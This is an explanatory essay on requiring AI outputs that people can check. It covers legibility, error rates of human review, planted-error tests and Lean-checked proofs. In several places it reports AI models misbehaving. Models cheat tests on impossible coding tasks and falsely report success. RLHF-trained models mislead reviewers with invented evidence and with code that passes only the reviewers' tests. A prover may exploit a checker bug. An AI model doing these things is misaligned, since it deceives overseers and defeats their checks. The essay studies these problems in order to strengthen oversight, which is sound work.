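# Requiring AI outputs that people can check, and what the requirement costs

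## The problem of outputs nobody can judge

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people responsible for them want. One way to define the goal is by a system's outputs alone, meaning the answers, documents, code and actions it produces. Under this definition, a system is aligned if an evaluator (the person, team or program that judges the outputs) would approve them. It is misaligned if the evaluator would prefer a different output that the system could have produced.

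Training AI systems on human judgement is practical because nobody has to write the goal as a formula. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. A good backflip is hard to define mathematically, but developers can train a system to maximise a human observer's approval. They train language models in a similar way through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer.

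All this assumes that the evaluator can tell a good output from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arranges tasks by how far that assumption holds. People can do some tasks themselves, so a system can learn those by imitation. There are other tasks they can't do but can still judge, as with the backflip. On harder tasks, people can't judge the result either, because the behaviour is too difficult to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. We cannot use the output-based definition for such tasks. The evaluator can still click "approve", but the click carries little information about whether the output is good.

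Length alone can make an output too hard for people to judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an AI-written legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. Agents that act on their own raise the same difficulty. As their chains of action grow longer, people can no longer approve each step, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

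### Three outputs of rising difficulty

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) uses a school math problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A model's solution multiplies 3 by 3 to get Shawna's age, 9, then 5 by 9 to get her father's, 45. Anyone who knows the multiplication table can confirm this in seconds, and will catch a deliberately wrong version in which 5 times 9 comes to 36.

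Computer code is harder to judge. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a compressed sorting routine, which a very capable but poorly aligned system might write if it gave up readability for speed or brevity. The routine is adapted from the bitonic sorter, a known algorithm that compares fixed pairs of positions in a fixed order so that many comparisons can run at once. Compact versions work out which positions to compare by manipulating the binary digits of the position numbers, and it is hard to see from the code why the list ends up in order. Everyone agrees on what a correct result would be, and a reviewer can run the routine and watch it sort. But the usual compact version is designed for lists whose length is a power of two, so someone who tests it only on lists of 8 and 16 items will not see it fail on a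 list of 10.

Long-range policy advice is hard to judge even after the fact. Irving and colleagues mention a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing (large-scale bond buying by a central bank) as an answer too big to show a judge whole. A recommendation about what the bank should do over the next decade is even harder to judge, because its effects take years to appear and are mixed with everything else that happens to the economy, and nobody sees how the rejected policy would have turned out. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call this type of work a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear evaluation criteria and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. They are writing about safety research, but the description fits economic policy well.

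Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more sweeping claim in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay for the research institute MIRI. He argued that people cannot inspect the outputs of a system much smarter than they are and tell whether the consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a huge and partly unknown world. This is too strong as a claim about all outputs, since a sum is right or wrong whatever anyone later does with it, but it is hard to dispute for policy advice, whose purpose is to bring about good consequences.

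An opaque output is one that the stated evaluator cannot judge, whether or not it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason not to treat such outputs as probably fine until a problem turns up. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. They also cite developers' own 2026 evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Many errors of this sort are still fairly easy to catch, but they suggest that a model may cheat or falsely report success when it cannot do a task.

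### The checkable-only rule

One way to fill the gap is to imagine a better evaluator. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* aims for the feedback a person would give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and could reflect on the decision without limit. Every output has a verdict by that standard, but nobody can consult such a person, so developers have to approximate the verdict. One method is debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge.

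The other approach keeps the existing evaluator, with a stated time limit and set of tools, and changes which outputs count as acceptable. Under the checkable-only rule, an output is acceptable only if the evaluator can check it and it passes, so outputs the evaluator cannot judge are rejected along with those found to be wrong. The two approaches are compatible. If a second model can point to the few faulty lines in the giant contract, part of the lawyers' job becomes manageable, though someone still has to show that the second model would find the faults that matter.

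*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) builds the same default into a formal procedure. A person questions a language model about a fixed claim for a limited number of rounds, and each check that the claim passes adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence crosses a preset threshold and rejects it as soon as a check fails. If the rounds run out before either happens, the person also rejects it.

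The threshold matters because passing a few checks may be weak evidence that an output is correct. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who has to confirm that a schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks exactly one. An organiser who checks five requirements at random will miss the broken one three times in four, so a schedule that passes is still, for practical purposes, unjudged.

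An output can be correct or incorrect, and the evaluator may or may not be able to check it, which gives four cases:

| | The evaluator can check it | The evaluator cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct output** | Accept | Reject by default: a good output lost |
| **Incorrect output** | Reject, having found the error | Reject by default: a hidden error kept out |

The rule excludes correct outputs that people cannot check. These include a working sorting routine that nobody can audit and excellent policy advice that a ministry has no means of assessing. The evaluator cannot make exceptions for these good outputs, because an output is opaque when the evaluator cannot tell whether it is correct or contains hidden errors.

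Rejecting all opaque outputs gives up the benefit of the correct ones to avoid the harm from the incorrect ones. Let *p* be the share that are correct, *b* the benefit of using a correct one and *h* the harm from using an incorrect one. Rejecting them all is better when (1 − *p*)*h* is greater than *pb*. If 95% are correct, rejection is better only if an incorrect output does more than 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That is unlikely for homework help but quite possible for a national economic plan. However, people cannot determine *p* by reading the outputs.

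The rule also depends on evaluators knowing which column of the table they are in, a weakness the table doesn't show. Someone who wrongly believes that they have checked an output will accept a hidden error and feel justified in doing so.

### Legible, correct, well written, explained

The rule requires outputs to be legible, meaning that a given evaluator can tell whether an output is right and would notice if it were wrong. Legibility depends on the evaluator, so a specialist in parallel algorithms may find the bitonic sorter clear when others do not. Legibility is also easy to confuse with other good qualities.

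Whether an output is correct is separate from whether people can follow it. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. Hired reviewers, given 45 seconds per solution, were slower and less accurate at judging these than the model's earlier work. OpenAI reports that their errors nearly doubled. A wrong solution can also be entirely legible, as with the one that makes Shawna's father 36, where the mistake is easy to see.

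Good writing is a more misleading substitute. Another solution from the same experiments concerns two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. It is written in tidy full sentences, but its arithmetic is wrong. It divides 1,150 by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers, gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. The correct result is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. The small model acting as checker gave this solution a high score. People can make the same kind of error. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024), in which explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. Length can mislead too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, tend to favour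 longer answers whether or not they are better.

An experimenter needs questions with known answers to tell whether an output is easier to check or only more persuasive. If a fluent style raises approval of right and wrong answers alike, it has not made them easier to check. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses such questions, giving one side of a debate deliberate rhetorical strategies and examining whether they sway the judge.

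A faithful explanation describes how the system reached its output. Kirchner and colleagues treat faithfulness and legibility as separate properties, either of which can exist without the other. A faithful account might be too complicated to help anyone judge the answer. It is also possible for a clear proof to establish an answer that the model first reached by a different route. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calls this "verifiability without transparency", because the user has grounds for accepting the claim but cannot see the process behind it. Some training methods make use of this separation. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), for example, one model rewrites another's finished solution in checkable form.

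### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues compare a legible output to a court's written opinion. People expect a judge to set out the facts and the law behind a ruling, so that lawyers, higher courts and the public can check whether the ruling follows from them. The opinion has to support the result, but it need not record how the judge reached it, which may have begun with a hunch.

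The practice deserves trust only if it has both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a court that has ruled correctly can write an opinion that a competent reader accepts. Soundness means that a court that has ruled wrongly cannot get its ruling past that reader, however cleverly it writes. The terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied this setup to neural networks. Together the two properties make up checkability, the version of legibility that researchers can define formally and train for.

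Soundness and completeness are useful only together, since an evaluator can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. They also conflict when the evaluator is human. Zhang and colleagues show that each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail by accident. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and the model always answers adequately, their result guarantees only about a 67% chance that a true claim passes 20 checks.

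The court analogy understates the difficulty of the AI case, because appeal judges are roughly as able as the judges they review, whereas the evaluator of an advanced AI system may be much weaker than the system. Soundness therefore has to hold against a writer who is better at the subject than the reader.

A developer can enforce the checkable-only rule by rewarding the system in training for outputs that a weaker checker can judge. The developer can also withhold opaque outputs from users or limit what anyone may do with them. As stated, the rule applies only to outputs, but whether that makes it a purely behavioural criterion depends on what people can learn about the system from a legible output.

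The main worries about requiring checkable outputs are weaker performance and competition. A system that must be legible as well as correct may perform worse, a loss known as the legibility tax. Yudkowsky holds that no output people could check would be powerful enough to matter most. Irving and colleagues wanted safe methods to be competitive with unsafe alternatives, but a developer who ignores the requirement can use correct outputs that a developer who follows it must discard because people can't check them.

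## Deciding who must be able to check, and testing that they can

Calling an output "human-checkable" doesn't specify who can check it, how much time they have or what help they get. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, give an example in which these details matter. A Python function takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. A language model wrote an assertion for it, a line of code meant to raise an error when the function returns something wrong. The assertion looks sensible but is faulty. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the assertion requires two. In an online survey, only 10% of the programmers who judged this assertion recognised it as wrong.

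Someone who runs the assertion on those two lists will see it fail at once. An interpreter alone may not be enough, because both worked examples in the function's documentation pass. One of them contains a repeated number, but it is in the second list, where it doesn't make the assertion fail. So the assertion counts as checkable if the standard is that programmers have an interpreter and instructions to try repeated entries, but not if they must decide by reading the code.

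A usable standard specifies five things: the evaluator's skill, the time allowed, the tools allowed, the tolerated rates of false acceptance and false rejection, and how hard someone may be trying to mislead the evaluator. For example, a developer might require that professional Python programmers with ten minutes and an interpreter accept at most 5% of wrong programs and at least 90% of correct ones, even when a model has written the wrong programs to be accepted. If any of the five is missing, two people can apply the standard correctly to the same program and still disagree.

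### Skill, time and tools

Reviewers need some knowledge of the subject. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), students who lacked it could not find the errors in complex AI-written code. Some added code to their projects that appeared to work, and discovered the faults only when it ran. But years of experience are a poor way to specify the required skill. In the main experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, two thirds of the 86 programmers were professional developers, and general experience, Python expertise and practice in writing assertions all failed to predict who judged correctly. A score on a sample of the same work is a safer way to define the skill.

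Reviewers' opinions of their own ability can't replace such a score. The programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 both when their verdicts were right and when they were wrong. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, found that 88% of participants who had consulted ChatGPT on one problem believed its answer was correct, and 71% said they could prove it.

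Time limits in experiments range from the 45 seconds that Kirchner and colleagues allowed for a school maths solution to ten minutes for a program. Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. This suggests that finding errors takes effort, though it doesn't prove that more time would have helped the second group. People may also not use all the time they are allowed. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that they rely on an AI more when checking its output takes a lot of time or effort. A standard that assumes an hour of review is of little use if reviewers will spend only five minutes.

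Tools can change the verdict even when the people and the answers stay the same. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge AI answers to questions about science news articles, having made about 30% of the answers wrong on purpose. They randomly gave each person one of three aids: the full article, three passages picked by a search algorithm, or an explanation written by a language model. Overall accuracy was similar, at 86%, 83% and 81%, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the groups accepted very different shares of the answers, and from these shares and the accuracy figures one can work out roughly how each group treated correct and wrong answers:

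| Aid | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average time for a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 seconds |
| Three retrieved passages | 84% | 19% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 seconds |

The researchers instructed the explaining model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, while telling participants that a different AI would check it. The result therefore applies to one-sided explanations, and a model that argued both sides might do better. Still, a standard that allowed reviewers "AI assistance" without specifying the kind would permit one-sided explanations.

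### What the two error rates do

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are correct, and reviewers accept 95% of the correct ones, or 760. If they also accept 10% of the 200 wrong ones, 20 of the 780 accepted outputs are wrong, or 2.6%. If they instead accept 40% of the wrong ones, 80 of the 840 accepted outputs are wrong, or 9.5%.

In general, let *p* be the share of outputs that are correct, *t* the share of correct outputs that reviewers accept, and *f* the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then

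wrong share of accepted outputs = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pt*]

Reviewers don't control *p*. If only half of the 1,000 outputs were correct, the better reviewers, with their 10% false acceptance rate, would accept 475 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones, and 9.5% of what they accepted would again be wrong. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong therefore depends on both the quality of the review and the quality of the system. Instead of limiting that share, it is better to set requirements for *t* and *f* directly and estimate *p* separately.

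A single accuracy figure is also a poor basis for a standard. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines verifiability as the expected agreement between human judgements and a gold standard. In the example with 800 correct outputs, raising false acceptance from 10% to 40% lowers agreement only from 94% to 88%, but the share of accepted outputs that are wrong nearly quadruples. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would agree with the gold standard 80% of the time.

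Measured error rates can be much worse than those in the example. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study recognised 74% of correct assertions and 49% of incorrect ones. At those rates, reviewers of the 1,000 outputs would accept 592 correct ones and 102 wrong ones, so 14.7% of what they accepted would be wrong, compared with 20% without review. They would also reject 208 correct outputs.

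How much false acceptance to tolerate depends on how much harm an error does. If reviewers accept 760 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, using those outputs does more good than harm as long as a wrong output does less than 38 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If they accept 80 wrong ones, the limit falls to 9.5 times. A company that estimates the ratio at 20 could rely on the first group of reviewers but should not rely on the second.

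### A test with planted errors

Nobody can measure false acceptance by watching ordinary reviews, because an error that everyone misses leaves no record. A tester therefore needs outputs whose correctness is known, deliberately including some with errors. The errors must not stand out by their style. Irons and colleagues had a model write plausible wrong answers, then checked them and edited some to match the format and level of detail of the correct ones. Kaufman and colleagues used mistakes that models had made, pairing a correct and an incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions. Real mistakes are closer to what reviewers will see at work, while planted ones let the tester choose which kinds to cover.

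The tester then randomly assigns reviewers to see either the answer alone or the answer with the explanation under test. Reviewers shouldn't know which model or training method produced an output, and nobody should judge the same problem twice. The tester applies the time limit in the standard and records how long each verdict takes. The test must also include correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. People who know that a third of the items are wrong may look harder than they would at work, where errors might be rare.

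Comparison with a group given the answer alone shows whether the explanation helps. Kaufman and colleagues found no overall benefit from comments describing the assertions, although they had preregistered a prediction that the comments would help. With exact comments, programmers took longer than with none (115 seconds against 94) and were not significantly more accurate. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made programmers significantly less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

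The number of planted errors depends on the claim the tester wants to make. Suppose the standard requires a false acceptance rate below 5%. A review process that lets through exactly 5% of errors catches each one with probability 0.95, so it catches all *n* of them with probability 0.95^*n*. To claim at 95% confidence that the process is better than this, the tester needs a result that such a process would produce less than 5% of the time:

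0.95^*n* < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

A process that misses 5% of errors has a 5.1% chance of catching all of 58 planted errors and a 4.8% chance of catching all of 59. A worse process has a smaller chance. Catching all of 59 is therefore enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. Claiming a rate below 1% requires 299 planted errors with no misses. If the tester allows one miss, the 5% claim requires 93.

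Even good reviewers can easily fail a test that allows no misses. A process that misses 2% of errors would catch all 59 only 30% of the time, so a tester who expects that miss rate should plan a larger test that allows a few misses.

A developer who tests several review processes and keeps the best one also needs more errors in the test. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the same calculation to work out how many labelled examples are needed to learn an automatic checker, and that number grows with the number of candidate checkers. If a developer tries 20 bad review processes on 59 errors, about one is expected to get a clean record by luck. To keep the chance that any of them does so below 5%, each process's chance must be below 0.25%, which takes 117 errors.

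The calculation assumes that the planted errors are drawn independently from the errors reviewers will face. Catching 59 arithmetic slips is little evidence that reviewers will notice missing assumptions, and if one reviewer sees all 59, the result applies to that reviewer rather than the whole team.

### More convincing, no easier to check

An explanation makes outputs more convincing if it raises both *t*, the acceptance rate for correct outputs, and *f*, the rate for wrong ones. It makes them easier to check only if it widens the gap between the two. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people with the AI explanation accepted about 7 percentage points more of the correct answers than people with the full article, and about 33 points more of the wrong ones. The gap narrowed, so the explanation made the answers harder to check even though it made them more convincing.

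Training can have the same effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback on two tasks. In the first, a small model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second, a model wrote programs and earned a reward when a program passed its two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because reviewers in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

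They then had people judge 250 questions per task, with outputs from before and after training. The 35 question-answering reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes and the passage. The 10 programming reviewers, students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which version of the model they were judging, and never saw a question twice. On questions that both versions got wrong, their false acceptance rates rose sharply:

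| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so reviewers fell back on running tests, which training had made the code more likely to pass. One wrong program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. Reviewers put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending a little longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

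The question-answering half of this evidence is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passage. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and it learned to sound correct instead. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer base model, accuracy in the general-preference setting rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. Some of this may be due to the new base model or to having the model reason step by step, since they did not test those two changes separately. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance,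 but it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study.

In a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team argued that cutting inputs short is common in training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents. With the passage withheld, the result is weak evidence about ordinary training on questions whose answers the reward can track, but better evidence about opaque outputs, where the reward can't track correctness either. The programming result is less affected. Training also cut off about a third of the programming prompts, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of that effect.

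Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, and false acceptance rose much less. This supports their view that the problem came from rewarding what reviewers approve of. Because training can change the false acceptance rate, developers need to repeat a planted-error test after it. A test of the earlier programming model would have put false acceptance at about 30%, but the same kind of reviewers accepted nearly half of the later model's wrong programs.

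### How hard someone is trying to mislead

The errors in a test may be honest mistakes, mistakes that survived training on approval, or deliberate attempts to deceive, and a checker's false acceptance rate for one kind may not hold for another. Even a system with no intention to deceive can get a wrong output past a good checker by trying repeatedly. Balcan and colleagues describe a model that replaces whichever step of its reasoning the checker rejects, and continues until something passes. If a checker accepts 5% of wrong outputs and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 wrong attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal: on most problems, the checker accepts no faulty reasoning, however it was produced.

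Zhang and colleagues, whose procedure for questioning a model appeared in the previous section, tested whether one language model could deliberately deceive another. They gave the first model the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and told it to defend wrong answers to a smaller model acting as checker. The checker accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. The rate was 9.1% when they also told the first model that the checker was smaller and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could easily be chance.

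The difficulty of the questions made a larger difference. When there was no instruction to deceive, the same checker accepted 15% of wrong first answers and 67% of correct ones on the science questions. On a harder set, from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the correct ones. Its approval was no evidence of correctness on the harder set, so a developer could not have inferred that it could check those questions from its meeting a standard on the science questions.

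To test a standard that accounts for possible deception, the tester should have a capable model plant errors, show it which ones reviewers caught, and let it try again. If reviewers catch every error, that result applies only to the attackers tested, and a cleverer one might still succeed.

### When the reviewer and the honest model both make mistakes

Zhang and colleagues take a different route. They work out what a review could guarantee against every possible strategy, when the reviewer sometimes bungles a check and even an honest model sometimes gives a useless answer. Someone has to justify three numbers for each check in advance:

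- *q*, the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the reviewer carries it out correctly
- *c*, the lowest chance that the reviewer carries it out correctly
- *a*, the lowest chance that an honest model gives an answer good enough for a true claim to pass

In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the reviewer makes a mistake, so its chance of passing one check is at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If the numbers are the same for every check and the reviewer accepts only after *n* passes, the guarantees are:

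chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]^*n*

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (*ac*)^*n*

The first limit sets a minimum number of checks and the second sets a maximum. The reviewer's reliability affects both, while the honest model's affects only the maximum. Neither guarantee requires the checks to be independent, but the limits on *q*, *c* and *a* must hold whatever happened earlier in the review.

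In one example, a person has to confirm the product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers (matrices), with at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 90% chance of accepting a right one. Multiplying the matrices again would expose any error if done perfectly. But the example assumes that the person manages this only 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product, above the 5% limit. The person can instead run several smaller random checks, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time. Five of these reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3% and still accept a right one at least 91% of the time. Four checks would accept a wrong product too often, and six would reject a right one too often.

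In other cases no number of checks works. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements. For each check, the organiser picks one at random and judges it correctly 90% of the time. If the schedule breaks a single requirement, each check has only a 0.9% guaranteed chance of exposing it. To keep the chance of accepting such a schedule below 5%, the organiser would have to require 332 passed checks, but has time for only 20. More time wouldn't help, because a correct schedule's guaranteed chance of passing all 332 is practically zero. The organiser needs a better check, such as software that compares all the entries at once. A proof assistant can check claims that can be stated in a formal language.

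The value of *c* is the hardest number to justify. It has to hold at every point in the conversation and against every model, including one that gives accurate answers but presents them in a way that makes checking error-prone. Zhang and colleagues point out that a success rate averaged over people or tasks does not establish this. A planted-error test can therefore show that a proposed value of *c* is too high, but it cannot prove that the value holds in the worst case. The guarantee also covers only a single review of one fixed claim. If the model may revise and resubmit its answer, the chance of a false acceptance grows with each attempt, as it did for the checker facing 20 attempts.

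The proposed experiment would randomly assign people to three groups with the same claims, tools and total time. The first group would check each claim in a single pass. The second would split the work into small checks, using evidence supplied in advance, and the third would make the same small checks but ask for evidence as needed. Comparing the first two groups would show whether splitting up the work helps, and comparing the last two would show whether being able to ask for evidence adds anything. The experiment has yet to be run with people, and the values of *a* and *c* in the matrix example are assumptions.

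## Accepting machine-checked proofs that no person can read

A proof-checking program can go through millions of steps without the slips a human reviewer makes, but it can only check claims that someone has stated in a formal language. Applying the checkable-only rule to a machine-checked proof requires deciding who the evaluator is. An enormous proof is opaque to a person working alone, but it may be acceptable if that person is allowed to run a trusted program. Mathematicians faced this choice repeatedly in 2026, as AI systems proved famous conjectures in a form that nobody could read.

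### What the checker checks

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software among mathematicians for checking such proofs. Its users share a library, Mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

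A user writes the statement of a theorem in Lean's language and then a proof, in which each step applies a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step and rejects the proof if any is invalid. Lean can also list the axioms that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs three standard ones, so an extra axiom would show that the author had assumed something without proving it.

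The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a language model can propose steps freely because the kernel will reject the wrong ones. In the terms used for provers and verifiers, the kernel supplies soundness, and completeness depends on whether the prover can write its argument in Lean. Formalizing a proof used to take a great deal of labour. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

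Fermat's Last Theorem had a readable proof before it had a formal one, whereas for the Riemann hypothesis the formal proof came first. Andrew Wiles published the readable proof of Fermat's theorem in 1995, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives its length as 129 pages. The formal version added certainty to an argument that specialists had understood for decades.

### The Riemann hypothesis

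The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, consisting of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The proof also covered a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

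Alpöge published only the Lean code, with no readable paper. In the note accompanying the release, he wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He left out a full written version because, although it would be routine to produce, nobody could read it. A footnote said such a document would run to more than 250,000 pages, and many people took the figure seriously. A few days later he apologised and said it had been a joke, according to *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times, but he stood by the proof.

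The Lean code is too long for a person to check. At ten seconds a line, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read it. The checker con-leche went through 1,468,418 definitions and theorems, including those the proof takes from Mathlib. Even a person who judged each one with 99.999% reliability would have only about a one in 2.4 million chance of finishing without a mistake. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, on the day of the release, that con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

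The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its library, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They organised their statement around four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days before the release in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises all four.

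| Buzzard's question | What could go wrong | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | It describes a different or easier problem | The theorem uses the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | The code is broken or incomplete | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | It alters a definition that the statement relies on | Two programs matched the theorem to a separate copy of the statement that imports only Mathlib |
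| Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | The kernel accepts an invalid step | Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof |

The answer to the first question is unusually strong. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published Mathlib's statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have tailored it to the proof. According to the statement, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, where the function is infinite, then the real part of *s* is ½. A number theorist who reads Lean can compare this with the textbook version in minutes.

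The generalised hypothesis lacks this advantage, because Alpöge's release came with its own statements of it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and explained why the release's Lean statements express the intended claims. Even so, people have to read only a few files. According to pengowray's map of the code, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 serve only to prove it.

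Anyone may repeat the check to answer the second question, but this can take a much bigger computer than most people own. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Sutherland estimates that rechecking the Riemann proof takes roughly 100 gigabytes.

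### Bugs in the checker

Buzzard's fourth question matters in practice. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a second checker that another programmer had written in a different language. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did inspect that part, but a separate bug in a week-old version caused it to accept the faulty expression.

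*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), a polemic against AI-generated mathematics, blames the double failure on blind spots that the two checkers shared. But by De Moura's account, nanoda's bug was unrelated to the kernel's. A third checker, lean4lean, did have the kernel's bug, because its developer had copied that part of the design. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

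Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Which is true hardly matters to someone setting a standard, because a system that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a bug in the checker when it can't find a proof. The tester therefore has to treat the prover as an attacker.

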